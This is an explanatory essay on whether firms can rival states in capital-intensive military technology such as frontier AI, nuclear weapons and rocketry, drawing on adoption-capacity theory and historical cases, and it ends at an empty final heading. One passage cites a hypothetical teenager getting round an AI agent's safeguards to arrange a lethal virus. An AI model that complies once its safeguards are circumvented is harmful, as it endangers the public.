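# Can private actors compete with states on capital-intensive military technology, including advanced AI?

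## What does it mean to compete with a state over a military technology?

A capital-intensive military technology requires a large investment in plant and equipment before the first usable unit exists. Nuclear weapons, space rockets and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems all fit that description, but they differ in who owns them. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), published twelve days after Hiroshima, put the cost of the bomb at $2 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Governments still hold every known nuclear weapon. *World nuclear forces*, an annual count by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that nine states had about 12,187 of them at the start of 2026. Governments also dominated spaceflight for decades, but a private company, SpaceX, made 165 of the world's 329 orbital launch attempts in 2025 with its Falcon 9 rocket (Aviation Week, 2026). Companies also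 build most of the notable AI models. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 such models for 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia.

Whether private actors can compete with states over capital-intensive military technology depends on what "compete" means and on which private actors and states are involved. A private actor here is a firm, armed group or individual that is not part of a government. Great-power control is a leading state's ability to decide who may build, own or use a technology.

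### Developing, owning and deciding

Competing with a state over a military technology can mean developing it, owning and operating it, or deciding how armed forces use it in war. A private actor may have one of these abilities without the others.

Suppose a company called Norvik develops a drone that can find its own way through air defences, and no government laboratory can match it. Norvik sells the drones to its country's defence ministry. When the ministry uses them in an attack, a general picks the target, a minister approves it, and Norvik finds out afterwards. The company has beaten the state at development but has no say in the war. If the guidance software instead ran on Norvik's own servers, which the drones reached by satellite link, Norvik still could not order an attack, but it could stop one by switching off the servers. Operating a system can therefore give its owner a veto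 over military action, though not command of it.

A private owner who commands no soldiers may already have used something close to that veto to affect a battle. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Elon Musk ordered a shutdown of his Starlink satellite service over part of Ukraine's Kherson region during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022 (The Kyiv Independent, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). SpaceX, which runs Starlink, called the account inaccurate (Particle.news, *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*).

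States can also veto some of what private owners do. *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026), from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies, notes that governments can impose "shutter control" on commercial satellite firms, restricting high-resolution images that might reveal sensitive information in a conflict. In the US, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026), part of the rulebook for government purchasing, bars agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental functions", which include commanding military forces and directing intelligence operations. The rule binds agencies, but it does not oblige firms to sell to them or settle what conditions a seller may attach. The AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such conditions in early 2026.

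A company can also develop and own an AI model while depending on other companies' machines to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, mostly rent their computing capacity from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry.

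None of the three abilities guarantees military success. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a state that pioneers a breakthrough can fall behind if it fails to integrate it into its operations. In adoption-capacity theory, political scientists study why armies differ in this respect by looking at organisational capital, meaning an organisation's ability to change its training, structure and doctrine to use something new.

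### Which private actors, and which states

Large firms are the only private actors that can plausibly match a state's spending on facilities and equipment. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Start-ups have ideas and investors but few facilities of their own, and many fail when development becomes expensive. The OECD counts more than 30 small-rocket projects announced over the past decade, only a few of which have reached orbit or entered commercial service.

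Armed groups, such as insurgent militias, seldom build capital-intensive technology. They buy, capture or adapt what others have made cheap. Individuals matter because they could do enormous harm with a technology even if they have no prospect of developing it or fighting a war. In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, 2026), Noah Smith imagines an angry teenager who gets round the safeguards on an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps on its own) and has it arrange for a laboratory to make a lethal virus. The scenario is speculative, and Smith offers it as an extreme case. A billionaire who acts through a company he controls belongs with the large firms rather than with individuals.

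States differ widely in their capacity to build advanced technology. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States hosts about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, though Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative. According to Stanford HAI, the United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, China 30, South Korea five, and a handful of other places one each. Rocketry is nearly as concentrated. Only 12 countries have ever put an object in orbit by their own means, and two of them made 83% of the launches in 2025. Whether private actors can compete with states is therefore hard to answer mainly for the United States and China. A firm may comfortably outclass the defence ministry of a mid-sized country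 and still be in no position to defy either of them.

Companies owned about 80% of the AI computing performance in that supercomputer dataset in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. The American lead and the corporate lead therefore consist largely of the same machines. Much of the dispute is over whether the US government can treat those machines as its own in a crisis.

### What the money buys

A producer's fixed cost is what it must spend before making the first unit, and its marginal cost is what it spends to make each additional one. Suppose Norvik spends $5 billion on design, testing and a factory, after which each drone costs $1 million to make. If *F* is the fixed cost, *m* the marginal cost and *n* the number of units, the average cost of a drone is *F*/*n* + *m*. If Norvik makes only the ten drones a ministry wants, the average is $501 million. If it can also sell a version to companies that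 inspect pipelines, and total sales reach 10,000, the average falls to $1.5 million.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Civilian sales spread the fixed cost over more units, so a firm with a large civilian market can afford facilities that a ministry buying only for itself might not. Someone still has to fund the $5 billion until the sales arrive. Often this is an anchor customer, a buyer (frequently a government) whose early orders make the venture viable. A rival that steals the design avoids some of the $5 billion, so its costs start much closer to the $1 million. Theft is one route for diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holders to others.

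Whoever controls a choke point, an input that is hard to make and easy to monitor, controls the technology that depends on it. High cost alone doesn't give anyone that control, because a rich enough competitor can always pay. If every Norvik drone needed a sensor that only one factory in the world could make, the government with authority over that factory could decide who flew the drones, without spending anything on drones itself. Chip fabrication may be such a choke point for AI. Stanford HAI reports that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

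### How an AI model comes to exist, and what it costs to use

A modern language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's computers feed the model fragments of text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. Leading models train on tens of trillions of these fragments, which can take more than 100 days. Further rounds of training then shape how the model follows instructions and carries out tasks. The parameters are fixed once training ends, and running the model means using them to calculate the answer to a user's request, piece by piece. Both training and running require vast amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips, and the industry calls this processing power compute. Training is mainly a fixed cost, which the developer pays before the model has any customers.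 The cost of running the model is mainly marginal and grows with use, although a firm with many customers must also build or rent a large stock of chips to serve them.

xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, contained 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion in hardware, Pilz and colleagues estimate. They find that the hardware cost of the leading systems has roughly doubled every year since 2019. Unlike a bomb, a finished model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Most developers of the strongest systems keep that file on machines they control and sell access over a network, so they can still refuse or cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up that control by letting anyone download the trained parameters, and users then need only enough compute to run the model.

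"Military AI" covers both narrow systems and frontier models. Narrow systems do one job, such as recognising a vehicle in an image or steering a drone on its final approach, and may run on a small chip inside the weapon. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and generally need a data centre. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) considers autonomy, faster decisions, cyber operations, targeting, and command and control to be likely uses. These involve both kinds of system, since targeting can be a narrow task, while planning a cyber operation looks much more like work for a frontier model.

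Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a similar distinction in an early 2026 statement quoted in Ben Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment* (Stratechery, 2026). He described the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine as vital, but said frontier systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones. He was defending a contract position at the time, and models have improved since, so his judgement of reliability may not hold for long. The difference in cost between drones and frontier models seems more likely to last. A reader of Smith's essay observed that the hobby of flying radio-controlled aeroplanes had produced what he called the leading weapon category of the century so far. The cost of either technology is therefore poor evidence about who can acquire the other.

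### Two arguments about where AI ends up

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell proposed as a general rule, with exceptions, that expensive or difficult weapons favour despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. His examples were tanks and bombers for the first kind and muskets and rifles for the second. He expected the atomic bomb, which was as costly as a battleship, to concentrate power in two or three super-states. He thought that if it had been as easy to make as "a bicycle or an alarm clock", it might have ended national sovereignty or plunged the world back into barbarism.

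The centralisation argument applies the expensive half of Orwell's rule to AI:

1. A decisive weapon needs capital that only states have, or else states forbid anyone else to hold it.
2. Advanced AI is such a weapon, or will become one.
3. Therefore advanced AI ends in state hands.

The diffusion argument applies the cheap half:

1. The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls over time.
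2. Civilian markets pay for further development, so the makers do not depend on the state's money.
3. Knowledge leaks, through publication, theft and the release of finished models.
4. Therefore control of advanced AI slips from states.

The opening premise of the centralisation argument appeals to either capital or prohibition, so if firms can pay for the plant, the argument rests on prohibition alone. Its recent defenders mostly rely on prohibition. Thompson argues that the United States will not tolerate an independent power structure built on AI, and that a company in that position must either accept a subordinate place or face destruction or the removal of its leader. Smith reasons from the state's monopoly on force: Americans may own a gun, but not a tank with a working main gun, and certainly not a nuclear bomb. Both arguments depend on AI becoming that powerful. Thompson concedes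 in Stratechery that current models "obviously" do not rival the US military, so the second premise, that AI will become that powerful, is still a forecast.

Some defenders also appeal to history. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), governments have brought under their authority every dual-use technology that materially changed the balance of state power, at least "in national security applications". That qualifier weakens the claim considerably, because a government can have full authority over how its own army uses encryption while billions of people use encryption without asking permission. The paper itself acknowledges that cryptography eventually spread beyond regulators' reach.

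"State hands" is ambiguous too. Nationalisation transfers a firm or its assets to state ownership, but a government can also control a technology it does not own, through licences, secrecy rules or conditions on contracts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that government control of frontier AI would not need literal nationalisation, "though it could produce a similar result in practice". The paper also describes the low level of state involvement in AI so far as a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. This could mean that AI is different, or that greater state involvement is still to come.

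The weak point of the diffusion argument is that it applies to "any given level" of capability, while the highest level can also rise. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which cheaper computing lets more actors reach an existing capability, from a performance effect, in which the same savings let the biggest spenders go further. Older capabilities may therefore spread widely while the newest stay with a few actors. Whether states lose control as a result depends on whether the older capabilities are already dangerous, as Smith fears, or whether only the newest models decide wars.

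Both arguments also leave out the possibility that the technology stays scarce and private. If the cost of training keeps climbing towards hundreds of billions of dollars, that trend alone will confine frontier work to "a tiny number of hands", as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes, with perhaps four projects left. Nothing in the economics requires governments to run those projects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that a company at the technological frontier could in principle build an automated military from scratch, very quickly, if AI had first set off explosive growth in industrial production. Such a company would have all three abilities, including the ability to decide to use force, which no contract with a defence ministry would have given it.

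## Why do some military technologies stay with a few powers while others spread?

Orwell sorted weapons by how expensive or difficult they were to make. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz added that an army may also have to change how it recruits, trains and operates to get much out of a new weapon, and money cannot easily buy those changes. His adoption-capacity theory holds that an actor succeeds with a military innovation only if it has the money and organisational capital the innovation requires. Horowitz tested the theory on states and armed groups and extended it to AI in a 2018 article, but did not test it on companies.

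### Money and organisation

The theory deals with major military innovations, which are large changes in how leading armed forces fight. A new machine alone does not count. Horowitz starts counting from what he calls the demonstration point, when the innovator first shows other states roughly what the innovation can do. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. Other states can then copy the innovation, try to counter it, ally with or against its owner, or stay neutral.

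Financial intensity is the amount of resources an actor must mobilise to adopt a military innovation. It depends largely on cost per unit, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, and civilian uses lower it because other buyers then share the fixed cost.

Organisational capital is harder to observe, so Horowitz estimates it from three signs: how broadly an organisation defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) gives the US Army in Vietnam as an example of an organisation that defined its task too narrowly. The Army saw its job as applying overwhelming firepower, so it struggled to take up counterinsurgency. For a state, organisational age means the years since a change of regime or defeat in a major war. Horowitz expects older organisations to be more rigid because more of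 their members owe their rank to the existing way of doing things.

An actor can adopt an innovation only if it has both the financial resources and the organisational capital that the innovation requires. A surplus of one does not quickly make up for a shortage of the other. Each requirement can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| What the innovation requires | Who can adopt it | Expected pattern |
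|---|---|---|
| Much money, much reorganisation | A few rich and adaptable states | Slow spread and a long lead for the first adopter |
| Much money, little reorganisation | Rich states, later some poorer ones | Slow spread that widens the gap between major powers and the rest |
| Little money, much reorganisation | Young or flexible actors, including small ones | Uneven spread, with established powers at a disadvantage |
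| Little money, little reorganisation | Almost anyone | Fast spread and a short lead |

After the Second World War, aircraft carrier technology spread further than carrier warfare, the practice of using the ships and their aircraft together as a fighting force. Most navies decided that carrier warfare was not worth the effort. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, they stopped competing, sided with the United States, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers instead.

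How exclusive aircraft carriers look depends partly on how Horowitz defines successful adoption. The Yale Review of International Studies reviewer objects that he seems to count only a supercarrier with a full escort group, so the United States qualifies but France, with its somewhat smaller *Charles de Gaulle*, does not. If adoption were a matter of degree, France would come close. The objection seems right, but it does not strengthen the case for private actors, since none of them has anything resembling either ship.

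Nuclear weapons cost a great deal, but Horowitz rates the reorganisation they require as low. Even a crude bomb is enormously powerful, so an army can benefit from one without mastering a new style of warfare. He expects the financial barrier to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience. A poorer state can also invest slowly, because a bomb is still useful if it is finished late, whereas a battleship may be obsolete by then. But we can't tell how many states could afford the bomb by counting those that have it, because, as Horowitz notes, many capable states chose to rely on an American alliance instead. The Yale reviewer takes the two Koreas as evidence that motive can matter more than means. South Korea gave up its programme after the United States extended its nuclear protection, while North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, built a bomb.

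The battlefleets of the early twentieth century rank in the middle on both measures. HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship of 1906 armed mainly with large guns of one size, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had a smaller old fleet to abandon, which helped it narrow Britain's initial lead. Private firms could already build battleships. The British company Vickers had built *Mikasa*, the Japanese flagship at the Battle of Tsushima in 1905. But a battleship earned no money in peacetime, and only navies had the crews, the bases and a reason to keep one.

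Horowitz uses suicide terrorism as an example of an innovation that costs little but demands a lot of an organisation. He cites an estimate that the materials for one bomb cost $150, but a group that adopts the tactic has to persuade people to kill themselves, change its recruitment and training, and accept the loss of members. Before the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa, al-Qaeda had money, committed followers and weapons, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had pioneered such campaigns, despite their theological differences. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia reportedly tried to adopt the tactic and failed. Older organisations such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, which Horowitz attributes to their age.

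### Does an organisation's age show how flexible it is?

Critics have attacked the theory's age-based explanation hardest. In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the suicide-terrorism data and concluded that the case does not support the theory. Horowitz replied, and Gilli and Gilli answered him in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity"*, which quotes his main points.

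The data cover 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which adopted suicide bombing. Horowitz calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later counts as 23 years old, although it never had time to grow rigid. The measure depends only on when a group began. That is a problem because 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the tactic was already famous. They may have adopted it because they were young and flexible, or because their founders wanted to carry out such attacks.

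Horowitz answered that he meant to capture the founding date. In his account, groups that began before 1981, just before the tactic's modern debut, had to abandon established habits to adopt it, while later groups did not. He also tried another measure of age and reran the statistics without the groups that had disappeared before 1987. Gilli and Gilli think the ambiguity remains, since founding after 1981 still correlates with having more examples to imitate.

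Gilli and Gilli also object that Horowitz counts every group that did not adopt suicide attacks as one that could not. They added a rough measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles the enemy army had per hundred soldiers, reasoning that groups facing a well-protected enemy have more use for suicide attacks. Once they included it, organisational age lost statistical significance at the 5% level in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that the number of tanks is irrelevant to most suicide attacks because they strike static targets, and that the vehicle data stop in 2001. Gilli and Gilli concede that their measure is imperfect but say that nobody has offered a better one.

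The Yale reviewer worries about circularity too. Without a precise definition of organisational capital, researchers may infer that an actor had enough of it because it succeeded. Horowitz tries to avoid this by measuring capacity just before an innovation appears. That is sound in principle, but for terrorist groups the main usable number it leaves him is their age, so the statistics give the theory little support. The al-Qaeda episode is still good evidence that a group with enough money can lack know-how. Gilli and Gilli do not dispute the general point, and in other work they found that organisational problems slow the spread of drone warfare.

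### Why copying a weapon got harder, and when it did not

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying military technology gives latecomers less of an advantage than it once did. Copying lets a latecomer avoid the pioneer's research costs and mistakes, but only works well if the latecomer can acquire the necessary industry fairly easily and learn the pioneer's know-how. Both conditions held in the age of battleships. Most Japanese warships in 1905 were British-made, yet by 1912–13 Japan had two battleships in service that surpassed their British counterparts in speed and tonnage. Germany caught up with the *Dreadnought* comparably fast.

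Modern weapons have far more parts that can interfere with one another than older ones did. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. With *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 300 components give about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 give about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find out which ones do. Software adds to this work. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 of 2006 had 1.7 million, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

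Much of the knowledge needed to make all this work is tacit, which means people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli was asked whether this made fears of Chinese cyber-espionage exaggerated. He replied that stolen designs help but may be incomplete or out of date, and may not explain how to produce a material or fit the parts together. He said China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. The 2019 article follows China's efforts only until 2018, so it can show that copying was slow but not that it would fail.

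The comparison between battleships and stealth fighters may also exaggerate the change. Robert Farley's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) objects that the *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, while stealth depended on cutting-edge research. It considers precision-guided munitions a closer modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. Gilli and Gilli's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) replies that second place may be worth little when a fighter has to evade an opponent's radar. Both points can be true, because complexity protects the leader much more in weapons that need original research and must beat a specific countermeasure than in weapons that others can assemble from available parts.

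Drones show how easy it is to misjudge whether a weapon will spread. Speaking to Gady, Mauro Gilli called the earlier belief that drones would spread quickly and widely "surreal" in hindsight, because drones were vulnerable and needed communications networks that most countries lacked. He was mainly thinking of the larger drones of that time. Small, cheap drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine.

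Complexity does not favour states over firms. Lockheed Martin, a private company, led the development of the F-22 and the F-35, and much of the tacit knowledge that China lacked was held by Lockheed's employees and those of its suppliers. Yet this expertise does not give such contractors control over the technology. They sell fighters to governments that Washington approves, because the law requires that approval and nobody but a government could easily use the aircraft.

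How long one state remains the only holder of a technology also depends on who its rivals are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the dates on which successive states acquired several strategic technologies. The United States first tested a fission bomb in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later, in 1958. The Soviet Union first sent a person into space in 1961 and the United States did so within a month, but China did not until 2003. In these cases the second state was at most about four years behind the first, while some later states took decades.

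Bostrom wanted to know whether one AI project could get so far ahead that no rival could stop it. If AI improved from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, even a short lead could be enough. If that took years, rivals with lags like these would probably catch up before it was complete. The list is weaker evidence about firms because it includes only states, and those that quickly matched the leader were superpowers already trying hard to do so. A first test or launch is also well short of a usable force.

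### Did gunpowder make war too expensive for anyone but states?

The best historical case that cost keeps military technology in the hands of a few powers comes from an earlier period. Richard Bean's *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) argues that changes in warfare between about 1400 and 1600 raised the size a state needed to survive. William McNeill's *The Pursuit of Power* (1982) emphasizes siege cannon, which could break the walls that had once let local lords hold out against a king. Few lords could afford enough guns to do the same to others. Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) describes how this process reinforced itself. Rulers built tax offices and borrowed money to pay for soldiers, the larger armies helped them collect more tax, and neighbours who failed to keep up risked conquest.

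This is consistent with Orwell's description of the musket as a cheap weapon, because the two accounts are about different costs. One musket was cheap, and a few hundred people with muskets could make trouble for a government. An army of tens of thousands, with siege guns, fortresses and monthly wages, cost far more. Even so, these costs did not concentrate all power in one state. McNeill points out that Italian engineers soon designed low, thick fortifications that cannon could not easily break, and he thinks they helped prevent one empire from taking over western Europe.

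Cost explains why small lords lost their military independence better than it explains why armies came to belong to states. For roughly three centuries after 1400, by Tilly's own account, European rulers relied heavily on soldiers recruited by private contractors. War was so expensive that rulers short of cash needed businessmen who had credit. In 1625, Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman, raised an army of tens of thousands for the Holy Roman Emperor, financed largely by credit and by payments extracted from the lands it occupied. The Emperor later came to suspect Wallenstein of treason but did not try to outspend him. Officers loyal to the Emperor murdered Wallenstein in 1634.

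Cannon are the best example of cost keeping a military technology with a few powers, but even there rulers also used the law against weaker subjects. In 1626 the French crown ordered the demolition of castles that the kingdom did not need to defend its borders. The order would have been pointless if cannon had already made those castles harmless.

### The company that had an army

The East India Company and the privateers offer a fairly clean test of whether private actors lost armed force because of its cost or because states stopped allowing it. If cost was the obstacle, private actors should have given up armed force when they could no longer pay for it. If states stopped allowing it, private actors should have lost it while they could still pay, and around the time of a law or treaty.

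Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company, an English trading firm with shareholders, in 1600. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, the richest part of the Company's territory. It spent much of the proceeds on soldiers, mostly Indian, who conquered more land for it to tax. Tilly's cycle of war and taxation therefore worked for a company too. The fiscal argument requires only a tax base, and for decades the Company's directors in London controlled one while answering to shareholders. The Company was an awkward kind of private actor, though, and one could say it had turned into a state.

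Parliament took that control away in stages. It put the Company's government under closer supervision in 1773, created a ministerial board to oversee its political affairs in 1784, ended most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and stopped it trading altogether in 1833. By then the Company governed India largely on the state's terms but still had its own army. A large part of that army rebelled in 1857, and the next year Parliament transferred the Company's territories and troops to the Crown.

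By 1858, the rebellion had discredited the Company as a ruler, and Parliament had the legal power and the soldiers to replace it. The Company's finances were often poor, and it had needed a government loan in the 1770s, but India's army had probably not become too expensive for it. The Crown took over many of the same forces and kept paying for them out of Indian revenue, on much the same budget.

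Privateers fit the second prediction even better. A privateer was a privately owned armed ship with a government licence, known as a letter of marque, to capture enemy merchant vessels in wartime. If a court decided that a capture was lawful, the owners and crew could sell the ship and cargo. Privateering gave governments extra naval force for very little public money. The United States licensed hundreds of privateers against Britain in the War of 1812.

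In the Declaration of Paris of 1856, Britain, France and five other powers agreed to abolish privateering, the licensing of private armed ships to attack enemy merchant ships. The rising cost of warships cannot have been the main reason, because owners could still afford ships armed for this purpose. Privateers did not need to match a battleship, and *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad warship, was not launched until 1859.

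### Why states withdrew permission

In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), Janice Thomson asks why states stopped authorising private violence abroad. She argues that rulers had authorised it for several centuries because it brought them wealth, extended their reach beyond what they could fund themselves, and let them deny responsibility when it went wrong. The independence that let rulers deny responsibility also made private violence hard to control. Privateers who lost their licences at the end of a war often turned to piracy. Chartered companies fought one another while their home governments were at peace, and drew those governments into conflicts they had not chosen. People who enlisted in foreign armies or launched expeditions from neutral soil could draw their own country into someone else's war.

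Other governments then demanded that the home state answer for what its people did, and a state that claimed authority over its subjects could not easily disown them. Thomson argues that states gradually settled the matter among themselves by accepting responsibility for violence that came from their territory and forbidding what they would not answer for. The US Neutrality Act of 1794, an early example, banned private military expeditions from American soil against countries at peace with the United States. On this account, the state's monopoly of force abroad resulted more from diplomacy and law than from the price of weapons.

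Cost still influenced who wanted the ban on privateering. Britain had the largest navy, so it needed privateers least, and it had a huge merchant fleet for them to attack. The United States refused to sign the Declaration of Paris, partly because its navy was small and it expected to need privateers in a war. States seem to have found it easier to prohibit private force once they could do without it. Thomson's account therefore helps explain how permission ended, but it does not prove that money played no part.

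Siege artillery and aircraft carriers are the best examples of weapons too expensive for private actors, although carriers are also hard to organise and no firm has had an obvious use for one. The East India Company and the privateers lost their military role because states stopped permitting it. The same is arguably true of Wallenstein, since the emperor who had let him raise an army later approved his assassination. Neither cost nor loss of permission explains why only states had battleships, since private yards could build them but only navies bought them.

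Prohibition tends to work better on groups that depend on states. Suicide terrorism spread despite government bans, among groups that were already outside the law and needed little equipment. The Company, by contrast, depended on a charter, and privateers depended on courts and ports. During the American Civil War, the Confederacy, which had never agreed to the Declaration of Paris, issued letters of marque. But Britain and other neutral powers refused to let captured ships into their ports, and the Union navy blockaded Confederate ports. With few places left to sell what they captured, many shipowners smuggled goods through the blockade instead.

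## Could anyone but a state have built nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technology that only a state can afford, but American companies have faced a legal prohibition as well as the cost for almost the whole history of the bomb. In 1946, a year after the first test, Congress put the means of making nuclear weapons under government ownership. Later episodes help separate the effects of cost and law. The US government invited companies into part of the business, the cost of that part fell, and some private groups ignored the law.

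### What the $2 billion bought

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. Reactors produce plutonium, which another plant must then separate from the used fuel. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, spent most of its money on producing these materials. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending by site through 1945, in the dollars of the time.

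| Part of the project | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (weapon design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
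| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for about 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the weapons, accounted for 4%. The design was hard, and Los Alamos employed many of the best physicists alive, but they cost little compared with factories on this scale.

The Manhattan Project cost more because it was rushed. Two enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, which used different methods, together cost $990 million, more than half of the project's total. The government built both at once because nobody knew which would work, and within about a year and a half of the war's end it had stopped enriching uranium in most of one plant. A country that started later, knowing that a bomb was possible and which methods had worked, could avoid much of this expense.

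Brookings also calculates an average cost of $5 billion per bomb in 1996 dollars, dividing the $20 billion spent up to August 1945 by the four devices built by then. Almost all of that was fixed cost, so a fifth bomb would have added little to the total. By the same accounts, the United States spent $64 billion on tanks and about $3.3 trillion on the whole war, so the bomb made up roughly 0.6% of American war spending. A large state could easily afford that, but few companies could have risked $20 billion on a product that might not work.

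### The companies that ran the plants

The government owned the wartime plants but paid companies and universities to operate them. Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted the chemical company DuPont to take on the whole plutonium effort. He told its executives in October 1942 that no other company could do it.

According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, DuPont sent some of its best engineers to review the research for a week, and they found no assurance that the project would succeed. They thought regular production might begin in 1945 on favourable assumptions, but that the odds were poor. DuPont accepted the work anyway, on unusual terms. The government covered its costs, protected it against losses and took any patents. Critics had called DuPont one of the "merchants of death" after the First World War, so it refused to make a profit and limited its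 fee to one dollar.

DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, and the scientists whose research it used had to accept a subordinate role. The company designed, built and ran the Hanford reactors and separation plants, the largest single construction project of the war. But the army took the plutonium, and DuPont had no say in whether or where the United States used a bomb.

DuPont could still refuse to continue. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it kept to that plan even after the Secretary of War asked it to stay. In 1950 it agreed to build new reactors for the government at Savannah River, South Carolina, but only if it had full responsibility and President Truman confirmed in a letter that national security required it. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont would again receive a fee of one dollar and hand over its patents. The firm ran the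 site until 1989.

Private industry could build the plants once government scientists had shown how the process worked, but it had no reason to pay for them. The government was the only lawful buyer, could own the plants itself, and was willing to lose the whole investment to get a bomb before Germany did. The situation is different for a proposed AI Manhattan Project, because the companies involved intend to stay in the business.

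### How the law closed the field and partly reopened it

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It gave the government ownership of fissile material and, with minor exceptions, of the plants that could produce it. The Act also set up a programme to restrict information. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the only other American statute to do so was its 1954 successor.

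Unlike ordinary secrecy rules, which cover documents that a government has produced or paid for, the atomic energy laws restrict information by its subject. A private researcher's idea about weapons or enrichment could therefore be secret from the moment he had it, even if he had never seen a government document. Officials called such ideas "born classified". The courts have never fully tested the limits of this power. In 1979 the government obtained an order that stopped *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

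The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run reactors under licence. By mid-1956 the Atomic Energy Commission had issued three construction permits for power reactors. In 1964 Congress also allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel. President Johnson wrote in a 1965 letter, reprinted in the Commission's *Major Activities in the Atomic Energy Programs* (1966), that nuclear energy "should not be regarded as a Government preserve", but that government control of its uses remained essential. Congress kept the ban on private possession of atomic weapons throughout.

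Uranium enrichment stayed closed to private companies the longest. The AEC prohibited private involvement in the technology until about 1971, then asked industry to build and own the next plants. It gave seven companies, including General Electric, Westinghouse and Exxon Nuclear, access to its classified methods. Abajian and Fishman, in *Supplying enriched uranium*, reported in 1973 that none had yet agreed to build a plant.

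This is some of the best evidence that cost kept companies out even when the law did not. A new plant of the existing type would have cost about $1 billion, plus roughly $700 million for the power station to run it. Government policy also made the investment riskier. Abajian and Fishman pointed out that the AEC might undercut a private plant with its own old ones, that detailed cost figures were still secret, and that a licence required an antitrust review. Both men were executives of a firm that wanted to build a cheaper kind of plant, so they had an interest in stressing these obstacles. Companies stayed away, and the US government remained the country's only uranium enricher for decades.

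### A fusion company under secrecy rules

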